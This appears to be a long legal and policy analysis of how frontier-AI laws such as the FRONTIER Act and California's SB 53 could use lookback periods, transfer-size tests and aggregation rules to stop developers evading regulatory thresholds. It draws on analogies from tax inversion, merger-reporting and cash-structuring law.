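A developer can wait out a lookback period, so the period deters evasion only if waiting costs more than complying. If avoiding a rule would save S dollars and each month of waiting costs C dollars, a period of T months works when C × T is greater than S. Suppose audits and reports would cost $20 million over a model's life, and the model would earn $50 million a month in profit. Within two weeks, a developer that had to keep the model off the market would lose more than it saved by avoiding the rule.

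Current figures suggest that keeping a leading model off the market is extremely expensive. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so 90 days without sales would cost far more than complying with any duty in the laws discussed here. Models also lose their value quickly. According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, and typical workloads cost about 25% less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, which came out in June. A developer that held back a model like Fable 5 for a few months would then have had to compete with one that did similar work for about a quarter less.

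Over longer periods the loss is close to total. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 16 months after releasing it and Claude 3 Opus after about 22 months, so a two-year wait would have outlasted both. The compute used for the largest language models grew roughly four- or fivefold a year for most of the past decade. At fivefold a year, a new leading model would use about 1.5 times as much compute as one held back for 90 days, 5 times as much as one held back for a year, and 25 times as much as one held back for two. After Medicaid's 60-month period, the ratio would be more than 3,000, and nobody would plan a business around selling the older model.

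All of this assumes that the developer can't use the model while it waits. If it transfers the weights to a sister company that starts selling access the next day, the group earns as much as before and C is close to zero. The developer can then wait five years as easily as 90 days, so lengthening the period wouldn't help much. A better rule would keep the original developer's duties in force until the period ended, or start the period only when the developer had given up both control of the model and the income from it.

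The same problem affects rules that add deals together. If the lookback period is two years, a company can avoid the rule by buying half of a rival's data centres now and the other half 25 months later. It can use the first half in the meantime, so the delay does it little harm unless it needs all the data centres to train its next model.

Waiting out the lookback period also works better for someone who wants a dangerous capability than for someone who wants sales. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon can still do so in three years, when no customer would pay for it. A lookback period can therefore discourage a company from leaving a commercial model with an affiliate until the period ends, but it offers much less protection against a group that wants the weights for an attack. For models over a dangerous capability threshold, the law should cover a transfer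 no matter how long ago it happened.

For ordinary commercial transfers, two years looks long enough. By then the model is usually obsolete, and training an equivalent has become much cheaper. Bankruptcy law's distinction between insiders and outsiders is also worth copying. Affiliates can easily arrange a delay between themselves, whereas an unrelated buyer who has paid for a model wants to use it. A law might use 24 months for transfers between affiliates and 12 months for all others.

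### Ordinary deals and old records

Longer periods catch more deals that have nothing to do with evasion. A developer that makes four significant transfers a year, such as licensing its weights to cloud companies or moving staff and models into a joint venture, would have to explain four transfers under a 12-month rule and 20 under a 60-month rule. If a regulator could set aside a sale up to five years later, the risk to buyers would also lead them to pay less for small AI companies, and investors who hope to sell those companies would invest less.

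The older laws have exceptions for this. In bankruptcy, a creditor can usually keep a payment that was part of ordinary business between the two companies, even if it arrived a week before the filing. A Medicaid applicant can show that a gift had nothing to do with qualifying for help. The tax regulations under section 355(e) narrow the presumption considerably. An acquisition after a spin-off can generally count as part of a plan only if the parties had an agreement or substantial negotiations about that deal or a similar one in the two years before the spin-off. The tax authority can use the four-year period to decide which acquisitions to examine, and the company can then show that there were no such talks.

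An AI law could similarly exempt hosting contracts on standard terms and transfers for outside testing. It should probably not exempt everything a developer calls ordinary business, because licensing weights to a reseller is ordinary business and also one of the easiest ways to move a model out of a company.

Evidence gets worse with time because staff leave, cloud companies delete logs, and data centres replace the chips used for training. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to keep each compliance audit while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, and to name the people who held significant stakes in them over the past five years. But these duties would begin only once a developer is large. To determine whether a company has just become large, officials would need records from its previous three years, when the bill would not have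 required it to keep any.

Companies usually need to keep their accounts for at least three years for tax purposes, so missing records are a small problem for revenue and spending thresholds. A rule that added up training runs over 36 months would be much harder to apply, because developers have no general duty to preserve training logs. The law could require any developer that trains a model with more than half the threshold amount of compute to keep its logs for the whole lookback period. Without such a duty, a long period would mostly help developers that keep poor records.

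### Changes made before the law takes effect

Developers usually get plenty of warning before new rules apply to them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) dates the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act to 4 June 2026 and the bill's introduction to 23 July. Its main duties for large developers would begin no sooner than a year after enactment. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, a developer would have had almost 21 months between the draft and the start of those duties to sell subsidiaries or give models to other companies. California allowed less time. The governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (Baker Botts, 2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the date it was expected to take effect.

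Counting revenue from before a law existed raises no constitutional difficulty. SB 53 first measured revenue for 2025, most of which developers had earned before the governor signed the bill. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the US Supreme Court explained that a law isn't retroactive merely because it relies on earlier facts. It is retroactive if it attaches new legal consequences to events that were already complete. A duty to publish a safety framework in 2026 concerns what the developer does in 2026, even if revenue from 2025 triggers it.

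A law can handle most early transfers the same way. If a developer moves a model to a sister company six months before the law takes effect, then from the effective date the law can treat both companies as developers of that model and require each to report incidents. This is much safer than a fine for the transfer.

Congress has sometimes gone further. In 1980, it made employers that left a shared pension scheme pay part of the scheme's unfunded costs. It worried that employers would rush to leave during debate on the bill, so it applied the charge to departures as early as about five months before enactment. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. R.A. Gray* (1984), although Congress removed the retroactive part soon afterwards. An AI developer that reorganises after reading a draft bill would be in a similar position to those employers.

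Retroactive taxes also survive if they have a rational purpose and don't reach back very far. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Court let Congress close an estate tax loophole retroactively, by about 14 months, even though the taxpayer had relied on the original wording. Justice O'Connor agreed with the result but thought that reaching back further than the year before the legislative session in which the law was enacted would raise serious questions. That is useful guidance for a tax bill such as S. 4825. Other financial burdens can also reach back too far. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Court struck down a 1992 law that made a company pay for the health care of miners it had employed before it left the coal business in 1965, although the justices in the majority disagreed about why.

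Criminal penalties have a firmer limit, because the Constitution's ex post facto clauses prevent Congress and the states from punishing an act that was legal when someone did it. Legislatures can still punish conduct that continues after a law takes effect. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia apply its ban on possessing alcohol to a man who had bought his before the ban. By the same reasoning, the proposed ban on superintelligence could probably cover a company that keeps a prohibited model after the law takes effect, but not one that trained and deleted it beforehand. The clauses don't normally apply to civil fines, but a court can treat a fine as criminal if it is punitive enough. The FRONTIER Act provides for daily fines of up to $1 million, which would make a retroactive rule tempting to challenge in court.

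Agencies sometimes avoid the question by saying that a new rule only explains what the law already meant, as the Commerce Department has done with its rule on remote access to chips. A legislature can instead openly choose a date before enactment. Congress passed section 355(e) in August 1997 but applied it to spin-offs after 16 April, around the time the proposal became public, and exempted deals already under a binding contract. An AI law could likewise apply from the day its sponsors published the transfer rule. The date of the first draft would be too early if the rule appeared only in a later version. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act, whose July text has no special rule for transfers before enactment. If the new version adds one, developers could fairly argue that they had no warning of it in July.

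### Entering and leaving coverage

A lookback period determines when a developer meets a threshold, but the developer's duties may start much later. After its first year, the FRONTIER Act would give a large developer 90 days to comply, counted from the date it first qualified. Ball proposes a similar spending test of $1 billion over a rolling 36 months, but his 120-day compliance period starts only when the company's audited accounts first show that it has reached the threshold.

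This small difference in wording could delay a duty by more than a year. Suppose either proposal is law by 2029 and a developer's spending reaches $1 billion in February of that year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer qualifies on 1 March and has to publish its framework by the end of May. Under Ball's draft, the audited accounts for 2029 might appear in March 2030, so the framework would be due around July 2030. A private company that never had its accounts audited might never have to publish one. Audited figures are more reliable, but a developer can estimate its spending well enough to know that it has passed $1 billion. A law could let it correct the exact figure later.

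The rules for leaving coverage are less carefully drafted than the rules for entering it. SB 53, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The definition has no time limit, so a company that trained one in 2025 is still a frontier developer in 2035, even if it has deleted the weights. The burden would be slight, because a company with no frontier model has nothing to release or report.

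SB 53 does seem to let a developer leave coverage by abandoning a training run. Its definition of a frontier developer also requires that the developer "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. A developer that starts a run planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore covered from the first day. If it abandons the run at 8 × 10^25, it hasn't used enough compute and no longer intends to, so it can argue that it is no longer a frontier developer. That seems right if the run has really ended, but if the developer resumes training on the same weights a year later, the earlier compute should count again.

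Neither law has an exit clause for the larger tiers. A developer leaves a tier when it no longer meets the test, which can take a long time with a 36-month lookback period. Suppose a developer has earned $200 million and spent $300 million on AI development every month for three years, then stops selling and training at the end of 2026. On 1 January 2027, its 36-month totals are $7.2 billion and $10.8 billion, which puts it in the FRONTIER Act's very large tier. It leaves that tier by 1 April, when its spending total is down to $9.9 billion, but stays in the large tier until 1 October 2029, when its spending total falls below $1 billion. Under California's revenue test, it would leave on 1 January 2028.

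Whether nearly three years is too long depends on what the developer still has. If it holds the weights of a dangerous model, shrinking may increase the risk, since it has less money for security and more reason to sell the weights. If it has deleted everything, an annual audit wastes effort. A drafter could end different duties at different times. The duties to secure weights and report incidents would last as long as the developer held a frontier model, however small the company became. Duties that exist because a company is big, such as outside audits, would end after it had spent a fixed time below the threshold.

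The EU's Digital Services Act applies a version of the second rule to large online platforms. A platform enters the top tier after averaging 45 million monthly users in the EU, and its duties start four months after the Commission notifies it. It leaves only after a full year below 45 million, which stops it from moving in and out as its numbers fluctuate. A similar exit rule would help the FRONTIER Act, under which a developer close to a threshold could drop out in the month its annual audit was due and return the month after. The bill gives the 90 days only to a developer that "first qualifies", so a returning developer would probably have to comply at once.

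The official could also move developers out of a tier by raising its threshold. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the increase would apply only to duties that arise after it takes effect. A developer that skipped a required audit before the increase could still be fined, so developers would have less reason to ignore a duty and lobby for a higher threshold.

Selling a subsidiary is the fastest way for a developer to shrink. The FRONTIER Act counts the revenue that a developer "together with its affiliates" had over the preceding 36 months, but it doesn't specify whether a company must be an affiliate today or only when it earned the revenue. If only today's affiliates count, a developer could sell its most profitable subsidiary on 31 May and exclude three years of that subsidiary's revenue from its total on 1 June. This is reasonable if the buyer is unrelated, because the business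 has moved and its past revenue can count toward the buyer's total. But if the buyers are the developer's own shareholders, the past revenue should stay in the developer's total until it drops out of the 36-month period.

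## Setting magnitude tests for transfers

Under a magnitude test, whether the law applies depends on the size of a transfer, not its date. If a developer sells most of its business to its own shareholders, the sale counts whether it happened last month or six years ago. The drafter has to define what counts as a large transfer, and older laws do this in several ways.

### Fixed amounts, shares and past patterns

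The simplest definition is a fixed amount, such as the $10,000 above which American banks report cash transactions. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act also uses fixed amounts to determine which mergers buyers must report to the government before completing them. According to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*, a buyer must report only if it will end up holding more than $133.9 million of the other company's shares or assets. If the holding is worth $535.5 million or less, the companies themselves must also be above a certain size.

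Other laws apply when a company parts with "all or substantially all" of its assets. The merger rules exempt purchases in the ordinary course of business but, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), not purchases of substantially all the assets of an "operating unit", meaning assets that the seller runs as a business in one place or for one product. There is no agreed percentage for "substantially all". The US tax authority has long treated 90% of a company's net assets and 70% of its gross assets as enough for an advance ruling on a reorganisation, while a Delaware court in 1981 applied the phrase to a sale of about 51% of a company's assets. The test suits factories better than model weights, because a developer that transfers a copy of its weights still has the original.

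A law can also test how much of the ownership carries over. Section 7874 of the tax code covers American companies that move abroad by merging into a foreign one. If the American company's old shareholders end up with at least 80% of the new foreign parent, and the group does little business in the parent's country, the United States taxes the parent as an American company. Between 60% and 80%, the group loses some tax benefits. Companies plan around these thresholds too. Pfizer's proposed merger with Allergan in 2015 would have left Pfizer's shareholders with 56% of the combined company, below the 60% threshold. The companies abandoned the deal after the Treasury changed how it calculated the percentage.

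For AI, an ownership test could cover a spin-off from a listed developer, which the usual definitions of an affiliate would probably miss. If the developer's shareholders owned 80% of the company that received its models, that company would inherit the developer's duties. Some spin-offs are independent, so the company should be able to avoid those duties by showing that it is.

The regulations under section 7874 also compare a company's payouts with its own past payouts. An American company could shrink before a merger by paying its shareholders a large dividend, which would reduce their share of the combined company. For each of the three years before the merger, the regulations add back anything the company paid out above 110% of its yearly average over the three years before that one. If a company normally pays $100 million a year but pays $500 million in the year before merging, the regulations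 add back $390 million.

This would work less well for AI developers because they grow fast. If a developer's transfers double every year, from $1 million to $2 million to $4 million, the next year's $8 million is 3.4 times the average of the previous three years, although nothing unusual has happened. Measuring transfers as a share of the developer's spending would remove much of this effect.

### What size tests do well

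A developer can't evade a magnitude test by waiting, an advantage that matters most for models with dangerous capabilities. Magnitude tests also don't burden routine business, so a developer that grants dozens of small licences a year has nothing to report if they are well below the limit.

Companies can usually find out whether a deal is reportable before they sign it. Their lawyers often write to ask the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies that review mergers. In one letter, a lawyer described a failing institution with about $140 million of assets and $180 million of liabilities, and asked the FTC to confirm that an independent appraisal, rather than book value, would determine whether the deal exceeded $50 million. A purpose test can't give companies that certainty, because the result depends on what a regulator later concludes about their motives.

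Because the test doesn't expire, a fixed dollar figure would go out of date. The cash-reporting threshold is still $10,000, which McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025) equates to about $1,200 in 1970, the year Congress passed the reporting law. The merger threshold rises with gross national product, and Foley's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* gives the previous figure as $126.4 million. Indexing a threshold to inflation or national income wouldn't keep up with the cost of training leading models. A percentage of the developer's assets would adjust automatically, although it is harder to calculate.

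### Cash reporting and the offence of structuring

By the mid-1980s, criminals were splitting cash deposits into smaller amounts, and Congress outlawed the practice in 1986 (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023, *Searching for Smurfs*).

eCFR's *Aggregation* requires a bank to treat cash deposits across all its American branches as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Three $4,000 deposits at different branches on the same day therefore make a reportable $12,000. Two $6,000 deposits are not reportable if they are made on different business days or at different banks.

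A 1988 Treasury ruling in *31 C.F.R. Appendix A to Part 103* describes a customer who exploited the same-day rule by coming in every day with cash to buy between $9,000 and $9,900 of cashier's cheques, and who tried to use different tellers. At $9,900 a day, the customer could buy $49,500 of cheques in a five-day week without triggering a report under that rule.

The structuring offence covers this customer if they meant to avoid the report. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. It sets no time limit between deposits and no minimum amount. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten if the offender was also breaking another federal law or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in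 12 months.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 had gone from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each to avoid the reports. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew this structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year. An AI law with a similar offence should state whether prosecutors must prove that the offender knew structuring was illegal, or only that the offender was avoiding the reporting requirement.

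Cash-reporting rules add up payments over different periods. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a business that isn't a bank must add up related cash payments over 12 months. For cash crossing the US border, the definition in BankersOnline's *Part 1010* counts amounts over $10,000 moved on one day or, if the purpose was to evade reporting, on "one or more days". The border rule is a good model for AI transfers because a short period keeps the calculation simple for honest companies, and a company can't escape the rule by deliberately spreading a transfer over a longer time.

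Cash reporting also works because the bank, not the depositor, adds up the deposits. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a comparable role for cloud providers, whose billing records already contain much of the necessary information. The proposal would also stop an AI company from avoiding the rules by labelling the use of its own data centres as internal. But a cloud provider, like a bank, sees only the activity it handles itself, so someone would have to combine the records of a developer that used two providers.

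Lowering the threshold doesn't end structuring. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* describes a temporary $1,000 threshold for businesses such as cheque cashers in parts of Texas and New Mexico. FinCEN, the Treasury agency that issued the order, is already encouraging reports of customers who structure transactions to stay below it.

### Evidence of bunching below thresholds

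Economists detect this behaviour by looking for bunching. They count transactions in narrow bands of value, fit a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold, and compare the curve with the actual counts near the threshold. If people are deliberately staying below the threshold, there will be more transactions than the curve predicts just below it and fewer just above.

In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) found that from 2001 to 2019 there were about 40% more American mergers than expected just below the reporting threshold. The excess did not appear at values further from the threshold, at the next year's threshold, or in hotel and property deals, which are always exempt. They also found that deals just below the threshold were more likely to include earn-outs, later payments that depend on how the acquired business performs.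 Earn-outs give the buyer some freedom in deciding what the deal is worth.

Mondaq's *Substance Over Form* describes Edwards Lifesciences' 2024 purchase of JC Medical, a maker of heart valves. Edwards paid $115 million upfront, just below that year's reporting threshold of $119.5 million, and agreed to pay more later. The next day it moved to buy the only other company testing a similar valve in the United States. The FTC alleged that Edwards had arranged the payments to avoid reporting the deal, and in July 2026 Edwards and the seller agreed to pay $12 million. Edwards said it had complied with the law.

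The most detailed evidence is from Colombia, where public bodies can use a quick purchasing procedure for small contracts. The threshold depends on each body's budget and changes every January with the minimum wage, so clustering just below it is easy to distinguish from clustering at round numbers. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) found 49,631 more purchases than expected in the last 5% below the threshold, which was 86% of all purchases in that range. The excess moved with the threshold from year to year, and they found none at the previous year's figure.

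Splitting explained little of this. Purchases just below the threshold were only 0.6 percentage points more likely than other small purchases to have a similar purchase from the same supplier within 45 days, compared with a base rate of 2%. At the higher threshold, above which a full public tender is the default, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found another method. Colombian law lets buyers increase a contract by up to half after awarding it, and 46.2% of the contracts bunched below that threshold later exceeded it. A rule that only adds up separate transfers would miss these increases, so an AI law should recalculate the value of a transfer whenever the parties enlarge it or make further payments.

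Firms don't always bunch below a threshold. *Adults in the room?* (2023) found no sign of bunching among small firms that could drop their audits by staying below a revenue limit, possibly because an audit costs too little to be worth avoiding. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart cite a study of American dialysis companies that found none around the merger threshold, which its author attributed to the legal risk of deliberate avoidance. AI developers have more to gain from staying under a threshold, and chip designers have already built products just under export limits.

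Jensen and colleagues found no bunching below the confidential limits that a Danish bank, Spar Nord, uses to flag suspicious payments, after examining about 50,000 transactions of one type and 250,000 of another. In simulations, their method reliably detected splitting when it affected 0.5% of transactions, so the bank's customers probably didn't know the limits or weren't using them. A legislature can't hide a threshold from the companies that have to obey it, but a regulator could keep secret the size at which it checks a developer's valuation.

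These statistical methods need thousands of transactions, and the few frontier developers will never make that many large transfers. A regulator would instead have to examine each transfer that falls just below the threshold, which is feasible because there would be so few.

### One research unit valued three ways

Suppose a law covers any transfer of more than 10% of a developer's assets. A developer moves a research unit of 60 people to another company, along with their training code and the weights of an unreleased model. The table shows three ways to calculate the percentage.

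| Measure | Research unit | Whole developer | Share | Over 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book value in the accounts | $0.4 billion | $20 billion | 2% | No |
| Research and development cost over three years | $1.2 billion | $15 billion | 8% | No |
| What a buyer would pay | $14 billion | $100 billion | 14% | Yes |

Book value is the worst choice for AI. American accounting rules generally don't let a company record its own research as an asset, so the $0.4 billion book value is mostly computers, and the weights and know-how add almost nothing to it. Merger law has the same problem because its test of company size uses the company's accounts. In *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024) estimate that companies would have to report about 263 more deals a year if that test included assets such as patents and unfinished research.

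Cost is much easier to prove, because the developer has payroll and computing records, but it can be far below what the research is worth. A team might spend $20 million finding a way to halve the compute needed for training, and the method could save another developer $2.5 billion of the $5 billion it spends on training each year.

The price a buyer would pay is the closest measure of what the recipient gains. It is also the easiest to manipulate, since a developer can sell the unit to a sister company for one dollar. For assets, the merger rules use the market value or the sale price, whichever is higher, and an AI law could do the same. A test based on compute, like the EU's one-third rule for modified models, needs no monetary valuation, but it would assign no value to a research team that left without a model.

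A sensible test would use cost and compute, which a developer can calculate from its own records, and add market value when an unrelated buyer has set a price. A transfer would meet the test if it exceeded 10% on any of these measures. This would cover some transfers that matter little, but it would prevent developers from choosing whichever measure suited them.

A magnitude test also depends on who values the transfer. The merger rule reproduced by LegalFix requires the board of the buyer's parent company to determine market value in good faith, but a board that wants to avoid a report has a reason to choose a low number. In another letter to the FTC, a lawyer asked whether such a valuation could stand if it was below the threshold but the buyer ended up paying more. An AI law could require an independent valuation whenever the developer's own figure is more than half the limit, and count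 future payments at their maximum until the parties know the real amount.

The definition of a transfer can matter more than the price. National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust* describes Google's 2025 deal with Windsurf, a start-up that makes coding tools. Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion for a nonexclusive licence and hired the chief executive and several researchers, but bought no shares. A test that counts only shares and assets sold outright would value this transfer at zero. Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster* reports that the FTC asked for public comments on such deals in March 2026. An AI law should count licences and hired teams along with the payments made for them.

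### Choosing the denominator

A percentage test also depends on which company's size the transfer is measured against. Google's parent company was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, so the Windsurf payment was only about 0.1% of the recipient's value. But it was most of the value of Windsurf, which OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy for $3 billion a few months earlier. The law should normally measure a transfer against the transferor's size, because the aim is to find out how much of a developer has moved.

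"Transferor" could still mean a whole group, one company or one unit. In the $14 billion example, a developer that belonged to a $2 trillion group would be transferring only 0.7% of the group. The merger rules use a much smaller denominator to decide whether a purchase is exempt as ordinary business. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a grocer who sells one of 12 stores. Each store is an operating unit, so the sale counts as all of a unit rather than a twelfth of the company, and the exemption doesn't apply. For AI, the equivalent unit would be a single model or research team. Almost every sale of a team would then be a 100% transfer, so the test would need a minimum dollar amount.

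A developer can also increase the denominator. If the $100 billion developer raised another $50 billion from investors before the transfer, its value would rise to about $150 billion and the research unit's share would fall to 9.3%. Leaving cash out of the total would prevent this, and using the developer's average value over the previous year would partly prevent it. A law could also combine the percentage with a fixed amount, for example 10% of the developer's AI assets or $1 billion, whichever is lower, so that very large groups couldn't make billion-dollar transfers unnoticed.

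### Exempting small transfers

Exempting small transfers saves a lot of paperwork. Orrick (2026) reports that American banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, and that an official audit in 2024 found law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports. The *STREAMLINE Act*, a bill pending in the U.S. Congress, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation. Hill (2026) reports in *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* that the Treasury Secretary told a House panel in September that the administration was moving toward relaxing the requirements.

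But a minimum size also exempts harmful transfers, even when nobody is trying to evade the rule. In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025) found that unreported mergers in which the buyer had little opportunity to manipulate the price led to less research spending and less competition than reported mergers. Sometimes the harm is deliberate. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimate that the buyer wanted to shut down a competing project in 5.3% to 7.4% of the drug company acquisitions they studied, and that these deals were disproportionately just below the threshold for reporting mergers. Large transfers by AI developers are far rarer than large bank deposits, so a low minimum would produce a manageable number of reports. A law could require a one-page notice for medium-sized transfers and apply its full duties only to large ones.

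A developer can also avoid any minimum by making a series of transfers just below it. If it gives a sister company 9% of its remaining assets five times, it never reaches a 10% minimum but moves almost 38% of its original assets. The law should add these transfers together and divide the total by the developer's size before the first one.

Adding up transfers seems to require a time limit, which would bring back the problems of a lookback period. The merger rules avoid this for shares because the threshold applies to everything the buyer will hold afterwards. A buyer that already has $100 million of a company's shares and buys another $40 million crosses the threshold, however long ago it bought the first batch. For assets, the rules add up only purchases from the same seller within 180 days. An example in the Code of Federal Regulations treats a purchase of assets and a later purchase of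 shares as separate deals.

The seller can also reset the total by dividing itself into separate companies. In another of the regulations' examples, a chain of 20 hardware stores is sold under five contracts of $12 million each, on five successive days. Each store is a separate company that leaves the seller's group when it is sold, so the earlier purchases don't count toward the later ones. Only the anti-avoidance rule, a purpose test, makes the five contracts one reportable deal. A developer could do the same by putting each model in its own company. An AI law should count everything that a recipient and its affiliates have obtained from the developer's group and still hold, whether they bought it, licensed it or acquired the company that owned it.

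## Comparing the tests on the same transfers

Lookback periods and magnitude tests miss different transfers, so it helps to try them on the same cases. Suppose a law covers developers with more than a certain amount of assets. To stop them from shrinking only on paper, it adds back some of the assets they have moved to other companies. A drafter might choose among these rules:

- The 24-month rule (A) counts any transfer to a related party in the past 24 months, whatever its size.
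- The single-transfer rule (B) counts any one transfer of more than 10% of the developer's assets, whenever it happened and whoever received it.
- The running-total rule (C) adds up transfers to related parties over the past 36 months and presumes evasion if they exceed 10% of the developer's assets.

Four developers have each transferred something to a sister company. Only the 1% licence in the last row of the table had nothing to do with staying below the threshold.

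| Transfer | 24-month rule (A) | Single-transfer rule (B) | Running-total rule (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of assets, sold 30 months ago | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Eight transfers of 4% each, all in the past 20 months | Catches them | Misses them | Catches them |
| Model weights copied two months ago, original kept | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Routine licence worth 1% of assets, three months ago | False alarm | Rightly ignores it | Rightly ignores it |

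The 24-month rule misses the largest transfer, which happened six months too early, but counts the licence because the rule covers transfers of any size. The single-transfer rule would still count the 40% sale ten years from now. But it misses the eight smaller transfers because none exceeds 10%, even though together they moved 32% of a developer's assets.

The running-total rule catches both the large sale and the series of small transfers. Like the single-transfer rule, it misses the copied weights, because a developer that keeps the original has lost none of its assets. The 24-month rule catches the copy if the law counts giving someone a copy as a transfer.

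A developer that knew the rules could move 40% of its assets under any of them, but some would slow it down much more than others. Under the 24-month rule, it could sell the full 40% at once and wait two years. Under the single-transfer rule, it could make five transfers of 8% in a week. The running-total rule would let it move only 10% in any 36 months, so moving 40% would take about nine years.

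The running-total rule can also count harmless deals. A developer that granted its sales company a new 1% licence every three months would reach 12% in three years, which would trigger a presumption of evasion. The developer should be able to rebut that presumption by showing that it gives unrelated resellers the same terms.

The results also depend on the buyer. If the 40% had been sold to an unrelated rival, the developer really would have become smaller. The 24-month and running-total rules would rightly ignore that sale, but the single-transfer rule would count it.

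Using the 24-month and running-total rules together would catch all three evasive developers but would still produce the false alarm. Exempting transfers below 2% from the 24-month rule would remove the false alarm, and the rule would still catch each of the 4% transfers. The law would then need a way to value the copied weights, because a test based on what the developer lost would value them at zero.

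### How tax law combines the tests

Section 7874 of the US tax code, which covers American companies that move abroad, combines tests of time, size and purpose. Tax lawyers call these moves inversions. The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) estimates that profitable companies that inverted between 1994 and 2014 cut their worldwide tax expense from an average of 29% of earnings to 18% within a year.

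| Provision | What it measures | Figure | Does purpose matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership tests | The old shareholders' share of the foreign parent | 60% and 80% | No |
| Presumption of a plan | Time between the acquisition and meeting an ownership test | Two years either way | No |
| Serial acquisitions | American companies the foreign parent bought earlier | 36 months before signing | Only if the parties cancelled an earlier contract |
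| Unusual distributions | Payouts above the company's past average | 36 months before completion, 110% of the average | No |
| Avoidance transfers | Any transfer of property or debts | None | Yes |

The U.S. Code's *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents* sets three conditions. A foreign company must acquire substantially all of an American company's properties under a plan or a series of related transactions. The American company's former shareholders must then hold at least 60% of the foreign company, by votes or value, because of their former shares in the American company. The new group must also lack substantial business activities in the foreign company's home country.

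At 80%, the foreign parent counts as American. Below that, for about ten years, the group can't use certain deductions and credits to reduce its tax on moving assets out of the country.

A company could try to defeat these tests by spreading the steps over time and denying that they were part of one plan. The statute prevents this with its four-year presumption of a plan, which the company can't rebut. It also disregards any transfer that is part of a plan with "a principal purpose" of avoiding the section. For some of the tax, the collection period doesn't end until three years after the company reports the deal, so the company can't wait out the deadline by hiding the deal.

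Companies also tried to lower the ownership percentage by making the foreign partner bigger. The statute excludes shares that the foreign company sells in a related public offering from the calculation, and Treasury regulations exclude some shares that represent cash and similar assets.

### The Treasury's two 36-month rules

A foreign company can also grow by buying American companies one after another, with each purchase allowing it to make a larger one while staying under the 60% threshold. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a foreign company has 100 shares. It issues 100 more to buy one American company in year 1, and 150 more to buy another in year 3. The second company's shareholders get 150 of 350 shares, or 43%. The serial acquisitions rule leaves out the 100 shares issued for the first company, so the figure becomes 150 of 250, or 60%, and section 7874 applies.

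The rule covers purchases in the 36 months before the parties sign the new contract. If they cancel a contract and sign a similar one to avoid the section, the 36 months run back from the date of the original contract. Earlier purchases don't count if they were worth no more than $50 million and gave the American company's shareholders less than 5% of the foreign company.

The Treasury explained in the IRS's *Inversions and Related Transactions* (2016) that it did not want the result to depend on whether the foreign company had a "demonstrable plan" for the second purchase when it made the first. The IRS's *Inversions and Related Transactions* (2018) adds that without a time limit, officials would have to identify every earlier purchase, and it would get harder to tell which shares came from which deal.

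The unusual distributions rule deals with companies that shrink before a merger. Suppose an American company worth $70 billion plans to merge with a foreign company worth $40 billion, which would give the American company's shareholders 64% of the new group. The American company normally pays its shareholders $2 billion a year but pays them $15 billion in the year before the merger. That reduces its value to $55 billion and its shareholders' stake to 58%. The rule, which LegalFix's *Disregard of certain distributions* reproduces, adds back the $12.8 billion that exceeds 110% of the past average, raising the percentage to 63%.

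Two details of the rule would be useful in an AI law. First, a company can't erase its history by moving into a new company, because the new company generally inherits its predecessor's payouts. Second, a company with less than a year of history has no past average, so all its payouts count as unusual, though this could be harsh on new AI developers.

Second, a company can't choose which part of itself counts as the original. If an American company spins off a subsidiary that makes up more than half of its value, the regulations treat the subsidiary as having spun off the parent. Without a similar rule, an AI developer could put its main models and staff into a new company and argue that the small remainder was the real developer.

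The Treasury rejected several requests to soften the unusual distributions rule. Commenters suggested shortening the period to 24 months, arguing that a company could hardly know three years ahead how much it would need to pay out. The Treasury replied in 2016 that big deals take many months to close, and that some companies shrink before finding a partner so that they have more partners to choose from. It also refused to exempt regular dividends and other payouts that seldom raise concerns, because each exemption would complicate the rule.

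A Texas court struck down the temporary version of the serial acquisitions rule in 2017 because the Treasury had not asked for public comments first. According to the IRS, the court found that the Treasury had the power to make the rule, since the statute lets it "treat stock as not stock". The Treasury reissued the rule in 2018. An AI regulator would need similarly clear authority to ignore transfers that companies design around its definitions.

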